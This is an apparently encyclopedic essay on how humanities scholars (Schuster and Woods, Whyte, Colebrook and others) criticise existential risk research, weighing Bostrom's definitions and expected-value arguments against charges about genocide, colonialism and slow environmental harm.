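# Humanities critiques of existential risk research, and the place of the humanities in the study of risk

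## What existential risk research claims and who in the humanities disputes it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers examine dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and badly designed artificial intelligence, and ask how likely each one is and what people could do about it. The field took shape around a 2002 essay by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. Since then, scholars of literature, philosophy, critical theory and the environment have criticized it. They object to how researchers define the worst outcomes, how much weight they give to people who may never exist, how they use probability, and the field's politics. These critics seldom deny that nuclear war or climate change is dangerous.

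### Bostrom's definition and his four kinds of disaster

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and it runs from personal through local to global. Intensity, which Bostrom later called "severity", is how badly each member of the group would fare. The original grid gives it only two values, endurable and terminal. Victims of an endurable harm, even a terrible one, can recover from it or find a way to live with it. A terminal harm either annihilates them or cripples them so thoroughly that they lose most of their chance of the life they hoped for. A life sentence is a terminal harm in this sense. Bostrom gave examples for five of the grid's six cells.

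| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defines it as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes many horrifying events, including a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could eventually recover, and genocide, which Bostrom classes as terminal but local.

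The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) supports the broader wording by arguing that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if humans evolved into another species or gave way to beings with the same intelligence and capacity for experience. She adds that only premature extinction can count, since the physics of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway.

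Probability in Bostrom's scheme is a matter of belief. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk at the time because the people involved could not rule out that outcome.

He then divided existential disasters into four classes, taking the names partly from the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity. A bang is the sudden extinction of intelligent life, by accident or by design. He thought the most likely bang was the deliberate release of bacterium-sized, self-replicating machines that could eat the biosphere. In a crunch, people live on but never become "posthuman", his word for a society of beings with far greater mental and physical powers and far longer lives,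 made possible by technology. A crunch could follow if civilisation collapsed after using up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, leaving survivors too little to rebuild with.

A shriek is a future in which posthumans appear but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined a single human mind, copied into a computer and able to improve itself, that seized power and arranged the world to suit its own preferences. A whimper is a future in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually drifts away from everything people now value. This might happen if beings who spent some of their resources on play kept losing ground to rivals who spent none.

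Three of these four definitions depend on posthumanity. Under this scheme, billions of healthy and contented people who stayed permanently within present human limits would be living through a crunch. The classification therefore contains a substantial moral claim, which comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Bostrom himself wrote that because a failure to develop technological civilisation counts as an existential disaster, the chance of avoiding such a disaster without technology would be nil. This follows from his definition, but it is not evidence that technology makes anyone safer.

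Bostrom's later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), replaced the four names with plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The yardstick became "technological maturity", the condition of a civilisation that has come close to the highest technological power it could feasibly reach. Bostrom also changed the second half of the definition to refer to the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable" development. The new wording shows more openly that the definition depends on a value judgement, but leaves open who makes it.

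### Why these risks are supposed to come first

The 2002 essay gives several reasons for treating existential risks as a special category. Nobody can learn from such a disaster by trial and error. Every country benefits when any one country reduces the risk, so each has a motive to leave the work to others. Bostrom also put the probability of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, but he called this a subjective opinion and gave no date. The essay does not include a calculation, which came in 2013.

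The calculation finds an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It starts from the number of people who could live if no catastrophe intervened. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any one time, each living for a century.

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

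If a project lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸), the expected gain is 10⁻⁸ times the value that the catastrophe would destroy.

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom valued the project at a hundred million lives or more. He considered his starting estimate of future lives conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. The project will almost certainly change nothing, and its value comes from a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of making an enormous difference.

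The arithmetic is sound, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions. One is totalism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Totalists count the absence of a happy future person as a loss, but many philosophers do not, and Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on theories that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same project saves about 80 lives in expectation, which makes it well worth doing but gives no reason to rank it above a good vaccination programme.

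The figure of 10¹⁶ also assumes that humanity will survive the present danger and go on to live for its billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that researchers have inflated estimates of this kind. Assuming that the danger will pass could inflate them greatly, and nobody knows whether it will. If every century carried a one per cent chance of extinction, humanity would survive for about a hundred centuries on average instead of ten million, the expected number of future lives would fall to around 10¹¹, and the project that seemed to be worth a hundred million lives would be worth about a thousand.

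Bostrom's practical advice is a rule he named maxipok, which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He introduced it in 2002 with some caution, as a rule of thumb that might help people who care about humanity as a whole to set priorities, and he granted that there are other moral objectives. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin therefore gives no reason to make extinction less likely.

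Bostrom took a harder tone in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he argued that for a risk-neutral total utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this line when it restates maxipok. Critics often read maxipok as a rule for everyone about everything, but Bostrom's texts support a narrower rule that applies only to the part of a person's moral life that concerns the impartial good. Within that part, the rule still gives reducing existential risk priority over almost everything else.

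### Three waves of research

The field has changed a good deal since 2002. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, SJ Beard and Émile P. Torres (2024) trace its history up to 2020 and distinguish three waves, which differ in values, definitions and methods. Both have worked in the field, and parts of their history are critical of it.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's essay. Its members combined the hope of a posthuman future with totalist utilitarianism. They studied risks mainly by tracing a causal chain from a single trigger to a global disaster and looking for a link to break. They also favoured arguments from humanity's place in time, the best known of which is the doomsday argument. It starts from the assumption that you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion have been born so far. Your position in the sequence would be unremarkable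 if the final total were 200 billion, but improbably early if it were 100 trillion. According to the argument, you should therefore expect human extinction sooner than you otherwise would. Beard and Torres remark that people outside the field tend to be sceptical of such reasoning, and that most would find the wave's larger goals absurd.

After 2009 a longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents in the field had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but they kept the aim of maximising value and made expected value their main tool. They treated probability as degree of belief, which lets a person assign a number to any outcome, however thin the evidence. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby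 Ord redefined an existential risk as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

Beard and Torres quote a passage in which Bostrom allows a one per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of conscious life, and concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his inputs give 10³² years of life, or about 10³⁰ lives of a century each. The error understates his case, so it does not affect his conclusion. Still, it is odd that a calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the argument, and some philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject the premises.

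The most recent wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They focus less on the trigger and more on the condition of the society it strikes. They call a volcanic eruption a hazard, the worldwide failure of agriculture a vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them an exposure. Even a modest shock can cause a catastrophe if it hits a fragile system. Members of this wave also hold a wider range of ethical views. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in philosophy and public policy, contrasts the sudden, technological "sexy" risks that the field prefers with "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. She thinks a catastrophe would be bad because of what it did to living people, not because a vast posthuman future would be lost.

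Much of the older framework survived this change, as seen in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Adrian Currie and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to a collection of papers from a Cambridge conference. They argue that research should cover slow and cascading failures as well as "knock out" events such as asteroid strikes. They begin with global catastrophic risk, which includes any risk of serious harm on a planetary scale, and treat existential risk as an especially severe kind of it. But they still use the definition of existential risk from Bostrom's 2013 paper.

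Beard and Torres say that the waves are not schools, that later waves have not replaced earlier ones, and that individual scholars have moved between them. When they wrote, they thought that a large share of the field's researchers, perhaps a considerable majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

### The critics and their disciplines

The humanities are the disciplines that study what people have thought, written, made and believed: history, philosophy, literature, languages, religion and the arts. Humanities scholars work mostly by interpretation and argument, and rarely by experiment. Critical theory is a tradition within and around these disciplines whose theorists examine how ideas that pass for neutral reason can serve domination. It began with the Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and social theorists that included Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno.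 Many writers now apply the name more loosely to much of the European theory that came later. In the environmental humanities, a newer field, scholars study environmental questions through literature, history, philosophy, anthropology and Indigenous studies.

The fullest of these critiques of existential risk research is *Calamity Theory*, a short book by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021). In the first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they examine the 2002 essay closely and object to its definition, its lists and its neglect of how unequally disasters affect people. Claire Colebrook, a literary and cultural theorist, argues that stories about the end of the world tend to mourn one comfortable way of life as if it were the world itself. The philosopher Philip Højme uses Adorno and Horkheimer to argue that transhumanists, in trying to escape the human condition, fall back into myth. Kim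 Hecker and James Burton have also criticized the field.

Most of this criticism targets the transhumanist and longtermist waves. Schuster and Woods acknowledge that most researchers now prefer the broader category of global catastrophic risk, but reply that the old standard persists. They cite Ord's definition, which refers to humanity's "longterm potential", and an early one by Torres, who then defined the loss in terms of the cosmic resources that humanity would fail to exploit. Beard and Torres's own estimate supports them on this. But Kuhlemann and the disaster scholars share several of the critics' complaints, and an objection that works against Bostrom may not apply to them at all.

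This dispute takes place within the humanities. Bostrom trained in philosophy as well as computer science, and he wrote the 2002 essay as a member of Yale's philosophy department. Schuster and Woods see him as a philosopher who has largely given up on philosophy. They say he cites very few philosophers and that his lists and typologies let assumptions pass without argument. The charge is overstated. The 2002 essay's bibliography includes David Lewis, Hilary Putnam, John Leslie, John Rawls and Schopenhauer, and Bostrom says that the question of what makes a future "desirable" raises a deep problem about value which he will not try to solve. The bibliography does lack his critics' tradition, that of Adorno and Hannah Arendt, in which a philosopher would ask where a concept such as "humanity" came from and whom it has served before using it in a definition. Bostrom works in the analytic tradition,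 in which philosophers fix a definition first and then test it against cases. Some of the sharpest objections to his premises have come from philosophers trained in that tradition. Amia Srinivasan, writing about effective altruism, asked why anyone should expect kindness and responsibility to meet the standard of the utilitarian's universal point of view, when a conflict might instead show that the universal point of view is wrong.

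## The definition of existential risk and the place it gives to genocide

Schuster and Woods begin with Bostrom's threshold, which requires an existential risk to be both global and terminal. No atrocity in recorded history has been both. In *Endgame Philosophy* they call the threshold "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and list what falls below it, including genocide, mass enslavement, world wars, the Black Death and COVID-19. They find the definition callous. They also think it is useless as a measure, because any event that met it would leave nobody to confirm that it had happened.

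The complaint about measurement is weak because people assess a risk before the event, and several of the disasters Bostrom describes leave survivors. The charge of callousness depends on what he wrote.

### The "ripples" and the population graph

In the 2002 essay, Bostrom classifies genocide as a terminal harm of local scope, along with permanent enslavement. His example is the annihilation of "several Indian nations". He therefore rates the destruction of a people as equal in intensity to extinction, and distinguishes the two only by how many people they affect. He also writes that calling a global harm endurable does not make it acceptable. He says a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be "extremely horrible" and could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

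The sentence that has given most offence comes from Bostrom's explanation of why people are badly prepared for existential risks. He argues that people learned to cope with danger by trial and error, through long experience of wild animals, poisonous food, earthquakes, epidemics and the world wars. He says that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determine the long-term fate of the species.

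Bostrom offers no evidence for either claim. The claim about suffering may be true proportionally, since World War II killed some 70 million people, roughly one in a thousand of all the humans ever born. The claim about humanity's fate is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay, which names the first test of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk. The United States built that bomb to win World War II, so if nuclear weapons could decide humanity's future, the war that led to them mattered to that future too.

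In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, a Good Robot interview about their book, the two critics say that the original model of existential risk treats past genocides as "blips" on the way to higher intelligence. "Blips" is their word, though "ripples" is about as dismissive. They also acknowledge that many people now in the field do policy research that does not use this early model.

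Schuster and Woods find the same attitude in a graph of world population from Bostrom's 2013 paper. His caption says that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. They think he uses the graph as proof that these events were not existential, but this misreads his purpose. Bostrom was warning readers not to judge how bad extinction would be by picturing a historical disaster and making it slightly worse. Right after the caption, he says that even the graph does not show how serious the matter is. An existential catastrophe would be bad mainly because it destroyed the future, and the sudden drop in population would be a smaller part of the loss.

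The critics have a stronger case when they object to what such a graph leaves out. If births elsewhere outnumber the murdered, the line keeps rising, and it does not show the loss of Yiddish-speaking towns across eastern Europe. A population count treats people as interchangeable, as does the totalist sum behind Bostrom's calculation, in which a new life can make up for the loss of another of the same quality. Schuster and Woods quote Stacy Alaimo, a scholar in the environmental humanities, who complains that pictures of the whole species hide poverty, drought and displacement.

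### From a classification to a ranking

Bostrom bases his ranking of which risks deserve the most money or effort on a further argument about the value of the future, rather than on his grid. He introduces the argument with a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that leaves one per cent alive. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise go on for another billion years.

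Suppose a government can pay for only one of two projects. One is certain to stop a genocide and save a million lives. The other lowers the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million, which on Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives saves 100 million lives in expectation.

10⁸ expected lives ÷ 10⁶ certain lives = 100

By this calculation, the second project is worth a hundred times as much as the first, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Bostrom makes the same comparison with a million lives, without mentioning genocide. Different assumptions about the future reverse the result.

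| Assumption | Expected lives saved by the extinction project | Compared with a million lives saved for certain |
|---|---|---|
| All 10¹⁶ future lives count | 100,000,000 | 100 times as many |
| Future lives count, but each century carries a 1% chance of extinction | About 1,000 | A thousandth as many |
| Only people now alive count | About 80 | Fewer than a ten-thousandth as many |

Genocide is "local" and extinction "global" in every row, so a critic who wants to change the ranking has to attack the premises about value and survival, not just change the definition.

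Even on Bostrom's premises, the government might do better to stop the genocide, because a genocide can start wars and draw in nuclear powers. If preventing it also lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in a hundred million, it would be the better project on his terms. He says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through its direct benefit. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so the government cannot use the calculation to decide which project to fund. In practice Bostrom relies on judgement. In a note to the 2002 essay, he says that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks, but would be a "drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

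This does not fully answer the charge of callousness, because when preventing genocide takes priority, it does so because of its side effects. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, saving the million victims counts as much as reducing the probability of extinction by one in ten billion.

A count of lives also leaves out part of what is wrong with genocide. Bostrom argues in the 2013 paper that if a small genocide is wrong, and a large one no less wrong, then "omnicide", the killing of everyone, is presumably wrong too. He adds in a note that omnicide would at least be impartial, whereas genocide is often racist or nationalist. He thereby concedes that genocide involves a wrong beyond the number of dead. Maxipok is compatible with such a wrong, since it governs only impersonal concern for humankind, but Bostrom does not explain how to weigh that concern against the wrong.

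### Arendt and the remaking of humanity

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life. Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide fits the second clause, an argument that does not depend on numbers.

Schuster and Woods take their main premise from Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist who fled the Nazis and wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She argued that totalitarian movements aim to transform human nature itself, and she called the concentration camps laboratories for testing such changes. People in the camps lost any place in a political community, which Schuster and Woods consider the basic condition of a human existence. They conclude that those who commit genocide want to permanently eliminate some ways of being human and impose a new one. Nothing in human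 nature prevents people from trying this again, so everyone is under threat.

One weakness of this argument is that it starts from what perpetrators want, while Bostrom defines a catastrophe by its outcome. The Nazis meant to remake humanity, but they lost the war. Still, a risk concerns what might happen, and Bostrom counts the atomic test as an existential risk because nobody at the time could rule out disaster. By the same standard, a movement that promised a thousand-year empire and had conquered most of continental Europe was arguably an existential risk in 1941. Bostrom can call a ten-year Reich endurable only because he stipulates its length, which nobody living under it would know.

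He could reply that no regime had the means to make itself permanent before modern surveillance, so the probability was negligible. That may be right, but it is a historical judgement that he does not argue for.

Bostrom's scheme can include a genocidal regime that takes over the world and never falls. In the 2002 essay, he counts a world government as a crunch if it uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt and permanently blocks progress towards posthumanity. An intolerant world government could produce a shriek if it allowed only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. In both cases, however, the regime counts as an existential risk because of the future it prevents.

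The difference also shows in the hypothetical case of a regime that exterminates a people, rules the world for a century and then gradually becomes humane. The perpetrators' descendants reach technological maturity and live long, happy lives for a billion years. Under Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, because humanity has kept nearly all its potential. On Schuster and Woods's view, one has occurred, because murder has permanently changed who human beings are and the descendants are living in the world the murderers wanted. Including permanent tyranny in the definition therefore does not answer the point Schuster and Woods draw from Arendt.

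Their view also has a problem. If the loss of any people drastically curtails human potential, existential catastrophes have already happened many times, and researchers would need another term for disasters from which nobody recovers. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes in 2013, offers a middle position. Adams thinks of humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". Bostrom uses the passage to show that people who are not utilitarians also have reason to prevent extinction. It gives them equally good reason to see the destruction of a people as a permanent loss to the project that later happiness elsewhere does not make up for, although this loss would be partial and extinction total.

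Schuster and Woods go further and claim that genocidal thinking originates in attempts to solve existential risks once and for all and to fix a controllable definition of the human. They give no historical example of this, and genocide is much older than the study of existential risk. They take a more modest remedy from Arendt, who wanted people to build durable public institutions because no technical or political solution can remove the danger people pose to one another. Bostrom would not disagree about the institutions. He calls peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies to prosper "obviously worthy goals".

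### What the paper counts show

Schuster and Woods also accuse the field of ignoring the scholarship on genocide, and they support the charge by counting papers. Bostrom had used the same method. In 2002 he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. In 2013 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and also searched JSTOR, an archive used mainly in the humanities and social sciences.

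| Search term | Scopus, August 2012 | Scopus, March 2020 | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Fewer than 50 | 100 | 66,809 |
| Dung beetles | 900 | 2,103 | Not given |
| Genocide | Not given | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | Not given | 138,280 | 134,089 |
| Existential risk | Not given | Just over 100 | Just over 100 |

The Scopus figures support Bostrom's claim. In 2012 there were at least 18 papers on dung beetles for every paper on human extinction, and in 2020 there were 21. The JSTOR figure seems to contradict his claim, but JSTOR searches the full text by default, so a passing mention in a book review counts as a result. Scopus by default searches only titles, abstracts and keywords.

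The JSTOR total for "human extinction" is also suspicious because it is half the total for "extinction" and one and a half times the total for "genocide". It is unlikely that half the items that mention extinction contain the exact phrase "human extinction". The search probably matched any text with both words somewhere in it, such as an article on how human settlement led to the extinction of island birds. The result for "existential risk" also suggests this, because a full-text search for those two words separately would have found far more than a hundred items. Schuster and Woods do not say whether they searched for exact phrases.

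They are right that there is a large literature on genocide, and they also point to extensive research on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. Bostrom had already granted something similar in a note in his 2013 paper, where he wrote that many scholars have studied individual existential risks and that only treatments of the subject as a whole are rare.

These totals don't show whether existential risk researchers read genocide scholars. That would require checking whom they cite. None of the 104 references in the 2002 essay has a title about genocide, which supports the charge better than the database totals do, but only for that one essay.

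### Lists, jargon and the word "humanity"

Schuster and Woods trace some of these omissions to the way Bostrom writes. They acknowledge that his lists are clear and concise, and compare reading them to reading a high-level government briefing. But they say a list leaves out history, hurries readers towards a decision, and suggests that experts and officials will carry it out. Terms such as "technological arrest" then come into use without much examination. Schuster and Woods admit to using plenty of jargon themselves, but they want authors to criticise their own terms and consult the public about them.

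One of the terms they pick out, "dysgenic pressures", is a stronger example than their discussion shows. Bostrom lists it as a possible crunch, in which people of lower intellectual achievement have more children until the whole species becomes less intelligent. He puts the word in quotation marks, notes that IQ scores have been rising, and concludes that natural evolution is too slow for the effect to matter. He does not mention that the word comes from the eugenics movement, whose ideas the Nazi state used to justify sterilisation and murder. A historian would probably have started with that history, whereas Bostrom presents the term as one more hazard, with the same kind of heading as resource depletion.

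The objection does not hold for every list. Bostrom says he ranks the possible bangs mainly to give people a basis for discussion, and he includes an entry for "something unforeseen" in each of his four classes.

Schuster and Woods draw on Theodor Adorno, who attacked what he called the "jargon of authenticity" in the work of Martin Heidegger and other existential thinkers. Adorno thought even "humanity" could become jargon. Someone who speaks warmly of what all people share can use the word to cover up the difference between hunger and abundance. "Humanity" then becomes "the most general and empty form of privilege". Schuster and Woods apply this to the population graph, where a rising total stands for humanity and the calamities can't be seen.

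Adorno's point applies even more exactly to Bostrom's grid. Bostrom defines intensity as how badly a disaster would affect "each individual in the group". One entry therefore describes everyone in the group, so the grid cannot record that a famine killed the poor and spared the rich. He could fairly answer that the grid is a simplification and that a fuller risk assessment would add this detail. Researchers in the field who study vulnerability and exposure now add it. But the grid in the 2002 essay does not show readers that anything is missing.

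### Whether a better definition would meet the critique

Hilary Greaves's survey of definitions gives some reason to doubt that this style of philosophy shuts down discussion. Greaves tests rival definitions of existential catastrophe against counterexamples. She finds extinction alone too narrow, partly because it leaves out permanent totalitarian rule. She then examines Bostrom's definition, which relies on the word "potential". If potential means the best future that is still possible, humanity would lose none under a world dictatorship that had a one per cent chance of being overthrown and would otherwise last until humanity died out, because the best future would still be possible. Yet Greaves thinks this takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe.

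She recommends replacing potential with expected value. On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures the fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. In simplified form, an event counts if

(V₁ − V₂) ÷ V₁ > α

where V₁ is the expected value of humanity's future without the event, V₂ is its expected value given the event, and immediate extinction has a value of zero. Greaves suggests that α, the threshold for a "large" fraction, could reasonably be 90 per cent or 50 per cent.

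If life under the dictatorship were worth no more than extinction, a takeover with a one per cent chance of later overthrow would destroy 99 per cent of expected value and pass either threshold. A conquest with only a ten per cent chance of becoming permanent would destroy about ten per cent and pass neither, although it would still carry a ten per cent risk of existential catastrophe. This approach handles the example of 1941 better than Bostrom's grid because it does not require knowing in advance how long the regime will last.

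Most genocides would still not count as existential catastrophes. If the victims made up one per cent of humanity, and the rest of history went on much as before, the loss would be about one per cent. Greaves does say in a note that a sufficiently large loss of value other than wellbeing could count in principle. Someone who believes that the existence of many different peoples is immensely valuable in itself could include that value in V₁, and might then find that a genocide destroyed a large fraction of V₁. But they would have to measure the existence of a people on the same scale as a billion years of other people's happiness, and I doubt that Schuster and Woods would accept that comparison.

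Greaves is further from the critics on whether an existential catastrophe must be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200, when things return to normal. Measured by expected value alone, this could be as bad as extinction. She suggests that a condition of permanence might usefully exclude the case, because it is unrealistic and the dangers that concern researchers would depress welfare for the whole of the future. The same condition would exclude any atrocity, whatever its scale, that ended and left humanity's later prospects intact.

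Greaves and the critics also disagree about where the harm lies, and no choice of threshold can reconcile their views. Greaves considers requiring an existential catastrophe to contain its own badness, as the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 included the deaths that helped make it a catastrophe. She rejects this requirement because most of the loss in a premature extinction lies in the future that never happens. For Schuster and Woods, the harm of a genocide lies in what perpetrators do to a people, and it would be just as great if humanity had only a century left.

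Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to using "existential" for so broad a category, and says that the category would ideally have a different name. A new name would at least stop researchers from seeming to deny that a genocide ends the existence of a people. But a funder who accepted Bostrom's estimate of future lives would still spend money the same way after the change.

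## Colonised peoples, other species and slow environmental harm

Scholars in the environmental humanities question the assumptions behind the definition of existential risk, so rewording it would do little to satisfy them. These assumptions are that humanity has been safe until now, that it faces danger as a single body, and that other species matter mainly as resources. The scholars argue from history, from scale and from the fate of other species. Critics of existential risk research often treat these as one argument, but the replies to them differ, and one can fail without refuting the others.

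### Worlds that have already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2018), in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, objects to describing climate change as a future horror that will disrupt a stable present. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has come to shape the whole planet.) He argues that many Indigenous peoples have already been through such a horror and live in its aftermath.

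In *Climate Change an Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe* (2019), Whyte recounts how the United States forced some Potawatomi in the nineteenth century to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles away, where they had to adjust quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. He quotes the Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer, who says global warming is "once again" forcing her people to adapt. Drawing on Candis Callison's work on Arctic peoples, he argues more broadly that colonised peoples have already endured what other people most dread from climate change, such as collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin and the breakup of a culture.

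He also reports that he has often discussed with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, the view that when a people loses access to an important plant or animal, the loss is comparable to that species becoming extinct. A family that was marched to Kansas, for example, lost the wild rice beds of the Great Lakes even though the plant survived.

Whyte imagines showing the present to his ancestors, the Anishinaabe (a group of related peoples that includes the Potawatomi) of the early United States. He suggests they would first notice that women had lost power and that peoples no longer dealt with one another by consent and trust, and he does not think the lost plants and animals would shock them most. They would see societies with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". The second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes losses that would "permanently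 and drastically curtail" potential. Whyte does not discuss Bostrom, so the similar wording is a coincidence, but it shows how well this half of the definition describes what happened to the Anishinaabe. The definition excludes their case, as it does genocide, only because it requires the loss to be permanent and to affect a larger group.

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski, the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro and several other scholars hold that the world already ended once for the native peoples of the Americas, when Europeans arrived. By one estimate, 95 per cent of the native population died between 1492 and 1610. *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), an excerpt from Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's book, describes two ways of imagining the end: a "world without us", which goes on after humans have died out, and an "us without world", in which humanity survives but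 has lost its environment. Bostrom's "bangs" belong to the first kind. Conquest and forced removal did something closer to the second, which researchers will miss if they look only for human extinction.

In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological apocalypse, and ask whose world its authors expect to end. They conclude that these authors care less about the future in general than about "securing white futures", and they look for better futures in the work of Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour.

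This charge concerns the authors' motives, and a list of whom they left out is not enough to support it. Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth, and he does not specify the race of his 10¹⁶ future people. Still, an author who uses an impartial definition can have a parochial view of which society should survive or recover.

Critics of apocalyptic politics also disagree with some people on their own side. *Apocalypse from Below* describes political theorists who have tried over the past decade to reclaim the apocalypse and affirm its value. Chipato and Chandler doubt that decolonial, Indigenous and Black visions of the future break with modern patterns of governance and assimilation as much as their admirers suppose, and warn that such visions can fall back into those patterns.

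### Why a total ending might still be different

"Unprecedented" can mean that nothing so terrible has ever happened to anyone, which Whyte's history shows is false. It can also mean that nothing has ever threatened everyone at once. Bostrom makes this second claim when he dates man-made existential risk from 1945, and no regional catastrophe refutes it, however complete it was for its victims. Whyte allows for this distinction, since he notes without objecting that the literary scholar Janet Fiskio calls today's climate change "unprecedented" while also criticising apocalyptic stories about it.

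Extinction would also leave no one to do what the Potawatomi did afterwards. In *The penalty of Adams*, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) writes that extinction "prevents any and all further choices", and that no future of any kind is possible unless people manage existential risks. His essay is a polemical review of books by Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker, and it lists Mitchell and Chaudhury in its references without discussing them. But his point applies to Whyte's concerns as much as to anyone's, because a people that no longer exists cannot restore its government or its rivers.

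Ćirković overextends this point when he treats the study of existential risk as the foundation of all thinking about the future. Survival is necessary for every later project, but so are drinkable water and harvests, and that does not mean water engineers should set every priority. How much effort survival deserves depends on how large the danger is and how much the effort would reduce it. His point also applies only to extinction, because people in one of Bostrom's "crunches", living on for thousands of years without becoming posthuman, would still have choices to make.

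Much of Whyte's argument still holds after this reply. Anyone estimating how often societies collapse has to decide which societies to count. A researcher who counts only modern industrial civilisation will find no collapses, while one who includes the societies that colonisers destroyed or broke apart will find a great many, most of which other people caused deliberately. Even a researcher who thinks extinction would be far worse than any past collapse can use that evidence to judge how likely a future catastrophe is and where it might come from.

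Whyte also considers future people, through what he calls counterfactual dialogue, in which people ask how their ancestors and descendants would judge the present and what advice they would give. He thinks descendants would want spiritual lives, trusting relationships and political leadership more than the exact preservation of any tradition. Longtermists also ask what future people would want from the present, but they usually answer on behalf of an immense number of strangers by adding up wellbeing, which takes no account of what a person owes to a particular people. Whyte answers on behalf of relatives to whom he has particular obligations, but his method does not help in comparing a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving everyone with a guaranteed benefit to a few.

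Some environmental writers also place the apocalypse in the past but, unlike Whyte, treat it as final. In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, Mathias Thaler (2023) examines authors such as Roy Scranton, who says that today's fossil-fuelled civilisation "is already dead". Thaler defends them against the charge of fatalism, arguing that they have given up on rescue but still hope for something good that they cannot yet describe. Whyte distrusts talk of finality because outsiders have so often described Indigenous peoples as the last of their kind, and he writes about what those peoples are building now.

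### What survivors know

Bostrom distinguishes endurable disasters from terminal ones by whether the victims could recover. People who have recovered from the destruction of their society therefore have evidence needed to apply this distinction, and researchers have reason to consult them without first deciding whether their catastrophe was "existential".

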